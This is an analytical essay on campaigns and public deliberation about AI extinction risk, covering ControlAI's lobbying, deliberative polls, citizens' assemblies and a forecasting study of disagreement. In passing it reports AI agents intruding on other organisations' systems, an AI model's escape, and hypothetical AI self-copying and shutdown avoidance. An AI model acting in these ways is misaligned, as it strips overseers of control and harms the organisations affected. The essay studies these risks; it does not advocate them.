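A lawmaker could sign the statement without thinking extinction likely. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. Even so, the staff and MPs who first saw the draft wrongly predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

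Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so the 48.5% would not apply to Parliament as a whole. Some people signed without a briefing. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings led to a signature, that would account for at most 78 of the 125 names. Most of the other 47 or so presumably signed by email or before their meeting began. Nobody tested how many of the 78 would have signed after reading a two-page letter.

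In place of a control group, the assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including these three.

| Campaign | Support | Time taken | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Individual briefings |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Public pressure and local referendums |
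| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | Pressure from constituents |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 signatures from MPs | 3.5 years | Mass letter-writing |

On these figures, ControlAI gained supporters at a rate of 94 a year with only about three staff working on Parliament, which is fast for a group that began with no contacts there. But the rate depends on the start date. The assessment counts from December 2024, whereas García Martínez says the briefings and requests for support began that September. Counting from September gives 75 a year, which is slower than the People's Pledge. The campaigns also asked for different things, and MPs who supported the Big Ask only had to sign a parliamentary motion.

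The comparison shows that ControlAI collected names quickly, but it doesn't show what the same lawmakers would have done without ControlAI. García Martínez says that support came slowly until the first 40 or 50 names, then more easily as supporters began introducing their colleagues. Constituents' emails, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress also helped. A lawmaker who signed in 2026 may have been responding to any of these as well as to the briefing.

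ControlAI could have tested the briefings by inviting lawmakers in random order, since it was going to contact all of them anyway. After six months, it could have compared how many invited lawmakers had signed with how many had signed among those still waiting. Sending some lawmakers, chosen at random, only a written briefing would also have shown how much the meeting added. Supporters would have talked to colleagues on the waiting list, which would have hidden part of the effect, but the test would still have been more informative than a comparison with a referendum campaign from 2011.

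Briefings also have to move people to act. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez's explanation to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez has since tried to mention practical steps earlier in the conversation. Some supporters have done much more than sign the original statement. In March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The signatories included 15 former ministers. A ban is a much bigger request than the statement made, so support for one is better evidence of commitment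 than the statement's 125 signatures.

The government said it did not support the bill. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI has changed what individual lawmakers do, which is an achievement, but its campaign has not yet been followed by a law comparable to the Climate Change Act, which followed the Big Ask.

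### When one person's action makes little difference

One-way campaigns can also lead people to act. Andrea Miotti (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used the group's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to their lawmakers. Many had presumably seen its videos, advertisements or newsletter, although some may have heard about it from a friend. The videos appeared on channels with more than 20 million subscribers in total, so even if all 30,000 people came from those channels, they would be about one subscriber in 700.

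It is hard to honestly tell those people that their message will make a difference. British supporters sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to between five and ten of the parliamentary signatures. That is about one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, and a signature does not itself change the law. Save the Children can describe what donations have paid for, but a campaigner against extinction risk can offer a supporter only a very small share in an uncertain result.

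The same difficulty limits what campaigners can learn from public health. Health workers encourage vaccination with motivational interviewing, a question-based technique. It often did worst in Argyle and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, but that is only weak evidence against using it to get people to act, because opinions and signatures were only loosely related in the petition experiments. However, a vaccine usually gives the person who receives it some protection whatever other people do, while someone who talks through their reasons for writing to an MP about AI may conclude, correctly, that one email won't make them any safer.

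Conversations about AI risk may therefore need to be about what many people could do together. A supporter who won't send one email among thousands might join a local group that meets its MP, where each person's part is easier to see. Counting signatures probably understates what emails achieve, since García Martínez says the emails made the issue more prominent for MPs, including some who later agreed to a meeting.

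## What happens when members of the public deliberate about AI?

Several thousand people have taken part in organised discussions about AI, in which they read a briefing, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Where organisers have reported an overall change in attitude, participants had become more favourable to AI. But they discussed subjects like chatbots and parole decisions, and none of the main exercises put human extinction on the agenda, so nobody knows which way a similar discussion of extinction risk would move people. Some supporters of deliberation now want a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace of AI development.

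### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Ordinary polls can't show this, because most people have little reason to study a policy that their own vote will hardly affect.

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes one such poll, held in 2021 on climate and energy. The organisers drew two random samples of Americans. They asked 962 people to deliberate, while a control group of 661 answered essentially the same survey at the same times without any discussion. Without the control group, they couldn't have ruled out that news events during those weeks had changed people's minds.

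The deliberators received a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, then met by video in 104 groups of about ten. Software moderated the discussions. It gave speakers 45 seconds at a time, prompted people who weren't taking part, and stepped in when someone was uncivil. Before a group moved on from a proposal, the software asked whether the group had covered both sides. Each group also chose its two most important questions for a session with a balanced panel of experts.

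Afterwards everyone answered the survey again. The deliberators' views had changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions, mostly towards more action. They didn't have to agree with one another, because a deliberative poll ends with individual answers.

Members of a citizens' assembly have to produce a joint result, usually a list of recommendations that they draft and vote on. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, helped convene one in 2024 about fraudulent online adverts that used deepfakes. As Tang describes it, the organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what Taiwan should do. They then chose 447 people who matched the population statistically and seated them at tables of ten. An idea went forward only if its supporters convinced everyone else at the table.

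That rule favours ideas that hardly anyone objects to, which suits a problem like fraud. It might work badly for extinction risk, because a single firm sceptic or believer could stop a table from agreeing on whether to limit AI.

### Where organisers can steer the result

Even honest organisers can bias the result, because they make choices at every step. The most basic is which question to ask. Participants who spend a weekend discussing how chatbots should use personal data get no chance to say they would rather companies stopped building more powerful ones.

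Even when organisers invite people at random, those with no interest in AI are more likely to decline. Organisers can correct for age or income fairly easily, but correcting for trust in technology is harder.

Organisers may have the most influence through the briefing. A briefing on extinction risk could accurately quote either the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% or a more worried researcher's higher one, and that choice could decide whether readers came away reassured or alarmed. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) defend deliberative polls as a fair way to change people's minds, but acknowledge that experts still choose what goes into the briefing and that nobody can do so from a wholly neutral position.

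Organisers face the same difficulty when they invite speakers. Many AI researchers hold views between worried and unworried, so a panel with one expert from each side looks balanced but leaves those views out.

A control group can't detect this kind of steering, because it can show that the event changed people's minds but not whether a different fair briefing would have changed them in the same direction. Organisers could test this by having worried researchers approve one briefing and sceptics another, then randomly assigning half of the groups to each. If both halves ended up with similar views, critics would have less reason to worry about who wrote the briefing.

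### What participants concluded about AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run or helped to run most of the large exercises on AI.

| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll on AI in the public sector | Deliberators and a control group | Placing refugees, getting people from welfare into work, parole | More support for using AI |
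| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with control groups | How chatbots should behave | More positive views of AI |
| National deliberation on AI policies, October 2025 | 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 | A Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people | None given in the lab's summary |
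| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | AI agents, which act on a user's behalf | Openness to riskier uses, given safeguards |

The clearest evidence that deliberation can raise support for AI comes from Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues' poll on the public sector. Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses Fishkin's lab, reports that participants became more supportive overall after learning about the three uses. The experiment had a control group, so it is better evidence than earlier surveys, which showed only that people who know more about AI tend to support it more.

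After a 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, with more than 6,300 people in 32 countries, Meta and Stanford held a 2023 forum on generative AI. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, participants discussed which sources chatbots should use, how human-like they should be, and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. Views of AI became more positive, especially among people who had known little about it, and the attitudes of users and non-users moved closer together. These are average changes, so some participants may have become more worried. Arnesen, Tai and Serban write in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that it is unclear how much the change varied with age, gender, education and income.

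The October 2025 exercise dealt with a law on predictive algorithms, not chatbots or more advanced systems. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists work, health care and housing among the topics, along with the legal responsibilities of companies that build or use the algorithms. The Colorado sample had only 52 members, so if half of them supported a proposal, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

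A month later, six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a forum on AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and nonprofit organisations checked the briefing for balance, and some also answered participants' questions. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but were open to it with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action.

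This was the closest any of the four exercises came to human control, and it concerned control over a single purchase or payment, not over AI as a whole. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that organisers asked participants about extinction.

It is also hard to tell whether the companies learned anything. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that participants' views underscored the importance of the company's "key focus areas". Confirming a company's existing priorities doesn't show that the public can change them, though Cohere may well have chosen its own wisely. Better evidence would be a product that a company changed or dropped because participants objected to it.

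### If deliberation makes people more favourable to AI

People learned more about AI and liked it more, much as the deficit model predicts. These results may be awkward for campaigners who expect informed people to share their alarm.

But support for one use of AI is little evidence of how people view extinction risk. Someone can welcome software that helps place refugees in suitable towns and still want to halt systems that might escape human control. The 2023 forum also came before the incidents of 2026. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. A briefing written today would have to include those incidents.

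A deliberative poll on extinction could raise or lower participants' concern. The climate poll shows that deliberation doesn't always reduce concern about a danger. But in AI Impacts' small test, most people who changed their estimate after seeing counterarguments lowered it, though they were reading alone and had no expert to question.

If a well-run assembly heard the case for extinction risk and voted to let AI development continue, a campaigner who had called for dialogue could still reasonably disagree. Losing parties keep arguing after elections, and a randomly chosen panel can't settle whether an AI system would resist being switched off. But the campaigner could no longer say that people accept the risk only because nobody has explained it to them. It would also be unfair to start criticising the briefing only after seeing the result.

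Campaigners have a good reason to ask for more than a single vote. People who lose a vote can usually try again, but nobody could reverse a decision that led to extinction. Campaigners could consistently ask for approval by assemblies in many countries, or by a large majority, before companies take the risk. Patients waiting for a cure could also die because of a delay, but people would still be alive to change the policy.

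### Pacing AI as a stag hunt

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise. Eleven days later, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that this wouldn't stop the race. Hélène Landemore is the political theorist whose account of democracy Cremer and Kemp had adopted.

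Landemore and Tang describe a race among AI companies within a race between the US and Chinese governments. American companies and officials argue against slowing the first race because, they say, China would win the second.

Landemore and Tang compare an AI race to a stag hunt, whereas many people regard it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them for days, but only if all of them keep to their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and leaves only if they expect someone else to leave. In AI, the stag represents a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare represents the lead that one company or country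 gets by racing ahead.

Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Higher numbers are better for the company making the choice.

| The company's choice | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 4 | 4 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 4 |

In the stag hunt, racing is worth 4 and slowing down is worth 10 times the probability that the rival slows down too. The company should therefore slow down if it thinks that probability is above 40%. Evidence that the rival is keeping its word could change the company's decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, the company does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival has slowed down, because racing is then worth 12 and slowing down is worth 10.

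The proposal depends on whether the leaders would prefer a shared slowdown to winning. According to Hendrix, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". If Trump means this, the American government is probably in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Verification could still help, because each country could promise to slow down only as long as it sees the other doing so. But the threat to start racing again would have to be credible.

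Landemore and Tang say that the players need verification and a witness they all believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some verification. But the companies would engage those evaluators and also define the risk thresholds, which is unlikely to reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

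They don't want every kind of AI to slow down. Two days before the essay appeared, Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang said that tools known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that developers should redirect the computing power they would have spent on systems "even further beyond our understanding than rockets" to safer areas. An assembly could reasonably be asked which benefits people want most, but it would need specialists to identify which systems are so poorly understood.

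### Could an assembly do this job?

Members of the public can't serve as direct witnesses to AI development, because they can't tell by visiting a data centre whether a company is training a dangerous model. They would have to rely on evaluators, and their main contribution would be to choose evaluators whom neither side controls and to watch how those evaluators behave.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly suggests that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. They also can't run an emergency response, but they can agree in advance on what officials may do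 in an emergency.

On this model, an assembly could replace the companies in deciding how much risk is too much. Evaluators would then have to turn that decision into tests of particular AI systems. No one knows how to convert "at most a one in a million chance of extinction" into a test score, and whoever does so will have a lot of influence.

Nobody would have to obey the assembly. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay published in August, Landemore accepts the same limit for a related plan, a global AI constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but has gained influence over decades. AI companies may move too fast for a constitution to gain influence that slowly. She adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. That would be a real penalty,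 but only the governments and companies that control the chips could impose it.

The assembly's lack of legal power matters less if it only has to act as a witness, because a witness just needs to be believed. Its independence may be the bigger difficulty. In August, Landemore wrote that citizens' assemblies need official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results, all of which have to come from public authorities. The assembly in the September essay, however, is meant to be independent of national governments. Governments could fund an assembly without interfering in it, as they often do with courts, but the US and Chinese governments would each have to believe that the other was not interfering.

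A global assembly would also be slow. Landemore would prefer a process lasting several years, with meetings in as many countries as possible, but concedes there may not be time. Under her August plan, companies would therefore start by using their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months, so there would at least be a text if time ran out. People would then discuss and revise the draft with each other online. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could finally approve, amend or replace the text.

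In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its chatbot Claude, in 159 countries, in one week. Getting a company to act on people's opinions is harder than collecting them. In 2023, Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and it was less biased in some areas than the standard model. Yet Landemore says that in January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude without public input of this kind.

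The quick version also puts the companies in charge of a process meant to restrain them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that found the values of 25 leading AI models were often more extreme than those of the average person in an 88-country survey. If such models summarised what humanity wants, the summary might well shift towards the models' values. Landemore recognises the problem and relies on the later stages to correct it.

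*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* is more optimistic about speed, and argues that randomly chosen panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technology. It cites ten European Citizens' Panels, which brought together about 2,000 people from across the EU. The panels are good evidence that people can deliberate across languages and borders, but weaker evidence about speed, because a panel can reconvene quickly only if it keeps the same members. Those members gradually become insiders and grow less like the public they represent.

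### How far the United Nations has gone

The idea of a global assembly on AI dates back to at least 2023, when Landemore, Sorota and Tang, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, called for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI. Before the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, Landemore wrote that there were plans to launch a permanent global assembly there. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, wrote that such an assembly was being set up by March 2025 but would begin with climate change.

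The most organised effort on AI is the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporting organisations. It wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In a white paper launched in July 2026, the campaign warns that governance without public participation will "lack legitimacy and risk public backlash", according to the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*.

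Connected by Data, the British organisation that acts as the campaign's interim secretariat, had been considering several designs. Its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a network of local dialogues that follow a common plan, with a global report combining their findings. Another option is an expert body that pays existing assemblies to discuss AI. A standing assembly on climate change, for example, could consider AI's effect on the environment. Both would be much easier to arrange than a new world assembly, though neither would produce one body that could speak for humanity.

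The campaign is still far from the role that Landemore and Tang have in mind. It has no power to inspect anyone, and it is still asking for a place in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But it has made a sensible start. At the end of July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, with practical steps the UN could take to support a citizens' track, and in September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

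For now, the UN mostly listens to experts and executives. On the day Landemore and Tang's essay appeared, the Security Council met to discuss AI and security. The speakers Hendrix (2026) names in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* are the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI's Altman warned the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Campaigners for a citizens' track will also have to win over a new secretary-general. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that António Guterres, who has often called for human control of AI, is stepping down after ten years.

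### Can talking to an AI replace deliberation?

DeliberationBench tests whether talking with a chatbot changes people's opinions in the same way as deliberating with other people. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, so they already knew how deliberation had changed opinion on each proposal. Half of the topics came from Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, and the others covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy.

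The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked with one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. About three-quarters discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. The models had instructions to act as discussion partners rather than to persuade people.

Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with an AI. This pattern didn't appear among people who talked with an AI about travel, so using a chatbot or answering the survey twice doesn't explain it. The relationship was statistically significant, but opinion didn't necessarily move the same way on every proposal. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants enjoyed some much more than others.

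Talking to an AI did not bring political opponents closer together. In the original deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. After the AI conversations it grew by 0.03, effectively no change. The overall spread of opinions increased slightly after the AI conversations, whereas deliberation had reduced it. This increase wasn't clearly different from the one in the travel group, so the conversations may not have caused it.

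Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that AI models may tell people what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would. Another possibility is that facts and arguments move average opinion, but people become less divided only when they meet someone on the other side. If so, a chatbot can provide much of what a briefing and an expert panel provide, but it can't replace the group of ten. That would support Landemore's decision to follow the chatbot consultation with discussions between people.

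None of the 12 topics was extinction risk, so the results don't show that a chatbot would be a fair guide to it. Without a deliberative poll on the subject, researchers can't compare a chatbot's influence with that of deliberation. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that old polls become a poor standard when the facts change, and they mention AI as a topic where this is likely. Anyone using chatbots for public deliberation about AI would therefore have to keep holding deliberative polls to check them.

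Some designers would have AI models simulate what citizens would say instead of asking them. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels argue in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* that this substitutes an algorithm for real participation. A simulation might predict an assembly's vote well, but it can't consent to a risk on citizens' behalf.

### People who were not in the room

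A deliberative poll can change the minds of several hundred participants without changing anyone else's. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if participants' opinions change a great deal, many people who didn't take part will disagree with the result and won't feel that it represents them.

This could easily happen with AI. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. If a deliberative poll found most participants content with the current pace, a politician who followed it would be going against what most voters say they want, and could only tell them that they would think differently if they had taken part. The same problem would arise if the public were relaxed and the deliberators were alarmed.

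*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* gives three answers to Lafont. One is that the result represents what the whole public would think under good conditions, which is useful to know but won't satisfy someone who disagrees with it. Another is to publicise the result and the participants' reasons so that other people can consider them. These people receive the outcome of a dialogue as a one-way message, and the paper warns that on highly polarised issues this may do little or even backfire. But for most Americans, AI extinction risk is still less tied to party loyalty than climate change is, so they might be more willing to listen.

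The remaining option is for far more people to deliberate. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a "Deliberation Day", when the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before an election. Software that moderates video discussions makes such discussions much cheaper to run, and participants rated it at least as highly as human moderators. The effects may also last. In earlier research by Fishkin and colleagues, face-to-face deliberation affected people's voting intentions a year later. A similar effect would interest AI risk campaigners, who have found it much easier to change people's beliefs than their votes.

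Experts are harder to add than small groups, which software can create in any number. In the climate poll, 104 groups choosing two questions each would have produced 208 questions for the panels. A million participants would produce about 200,000 questions. Even if an AI system merged the duplicates, nearly all participants would be watching experts answer someone else's question.

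## Can mediated discussion narrow disagreement about AI extinction risk?

In 2023, 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity spent eight weeks discussing it with 11 people who were much more worried, and mediators helped them look for the sources of their disagreement. By the end, each side could explain the other's arguments, but their typical estimates were still more than a hundredfold apart. An AI system has been better at bringing people together, by writing statements on questions such as the voting age that divided groups will endorse, but people can endorse the same statement and still expect very different futures.

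### What a mediator does

In a dispute about facts or forecasts, a mediator works with the people who disagree to find where their reasoning diverges and what evidence would change each side's mind. A debate moderator, by contrast, divides up speaking time, keeps people civil and leaves the audience to decide who won. The mediator doesn't have to know who is right, but it would be a mistake to settle on an estimate halfway between the two sides, because their agreement wouldn't make it true.

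Koçak, Puranam and Truong argue in *Why They Disagree* (2025) that the remedy depends on the kind of disagreement. New data can settle a dispute about present facts, research can test beliefs about causes, and forecasts may converge as events unfold. People who want different things may have to negotiate, and people who use a word differently need a translation. For example, two people could argue for an hour about whether AI will "take control" before discovering that only one of them thinks the phrase covers a society that follows AI advice.

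Scientists sometimes settle disputes through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly design a test of their competing claims, often with a neutral arbiter. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The three who had been arbiters described pausing heated meetings, moving opponents onto separate email threads and chasing busy people to keep the work going. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, to avoid favouring either side.

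### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, first tried to get people to persuade each other about AI risk in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records of predicting events). They worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

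Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recount in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

Critics blamed the tournament's design. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant admitted being unprepared to explain why AI deserved more attention in 2022. If these critics were right, a longer discussion with better advocates should have brought the two sides closer.

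### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

The institute organised that discussion in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, the exercise tested whether committed opponents could converge, and it can't show what typical experts would conclude.

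The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics had more to read, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. If the sceptics' main problem had been a lack of information, the reading and sessions should have supplied much of what they lacked.

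The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimate of the risk. The institute wanted cruxes that events would settle by 2030. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and then suggest cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, started discussion threads on the main disagreements, and stepped in when an exchange turned combative. The institute called these staff moderators, but they mostly worked as mediators.

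Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Staff turned the best 33 into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four into questions for longer ones of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid being shut down by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The question is a good crux because both answers are quite possible and either would change her estimate. Two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would have raised the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the sceptics thought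 such incidents so unlikely that they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

| Estimated chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were starting to react, so these three might have become more hopeful without any discussion, although one of them also mentioned thinking harder about regulation. A fourth member cited a better understanding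 of how often other species had died out after humans arose, and another gave no reason.

The sixth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which is not a sign of reassurance. The institute counted as catastrophe only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. A permanent loss of human control that left billions of people alive would not qualify.

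Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The institute had no comparison group of people who followed the news without joining the discussion, so mediation may have contributed little to even the small convergence.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

The institute first considered whether the two sides had failed to understand each other. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong quickly, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants gave much the same summary of the sceptics' case. The sceptics could also explain why the concerned group expected AI to be hard to control and companies to be careless.

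Some participants still felt misunderstood, and someone can summarise an argument accurately without appreciating how strong it is. But few members of the public will spend 80 hours on the subject. If the median sceptic still put the risk at 0.12% after doing so, a clearer leaflet is unlikely to persuade similar people.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would find three abilities in the most advanced models by the end of 2030: devising ways to copy themselves, acquiring resources, and avoiding being switched off outside a controlled environment. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If METR or a similar project did find them, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe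 would rise tenfold, to 1%. On average, though, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. An incident like the OpenAI model's escape in 2026 is relevant, but an escape alone would not demonstrate all three abilities.

The most informative question for each side about the years to 2030 was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. The median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction reached 5%, but would not change if several leading AI alignment researchers became half as worried. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if those researchers became half as worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would change their estimates mainly because they inferred that their peers had learned something important, though they might also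 be conforming.

Some popular subjects of debate were useless as cruxes. Faster economic growth would not have changed the median estimate on either side, and most progress in AI's abilities would not have changed the sceptics' estimates much. The second result matters because forecasters have since proved too cautious about AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The online entry *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, in the You On AI Field Guide, reports that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved.

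The median sceptic had put the extinction risk at 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't, so such progress was never going to settle the argument. The concerned side could reasonably ask why sceptics who misjudged the pace of AI should be trusted about where it leads, but the experts' forecasts of that pace had been too cautious as well.

Expectations about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

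Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI and the concerned group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) includes among its many thought-provoking conclusions that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that time. The agreement is striking, but the question had also become much broader, covering nine more centuries and including outcomes short of extinction, such as a halving of the population or very low well-being. It is also hard to see what evidence could test a forecast for the year 3000.

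The last explanation was that the two sides had different views of the world. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after a more intelligent species, humans, reached their continents. The explanation is plausible, but it overlaps with the previous one, because someone who expects the world to change slowly will naturally put the rise of AI in 2450. A mediator can help people identify the comparison they are starting from, but no experiment can show them which comparison is right.

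### What the two sides gained without agreeing

The participants now have a public record of what each side expected by 2030 and what would change its mind. They also know that some familiar arguments aren't worth having. A concerned researcher who wants to persuade a superforecaster should probably spend less time discussing economic growth and more on demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

Some participants disagreed less about policy than about how likely a disaster was. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The median sceptic put the chance of such a disaster at 1%. If other sceptics felt the same way, the two sides might agree on safety tests without settling their argument about extinction. They would find it harder to agree on a worldwide halt to AI development, because its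 drawbacks are easier to justify if the risk is 25% than if it is 1%.

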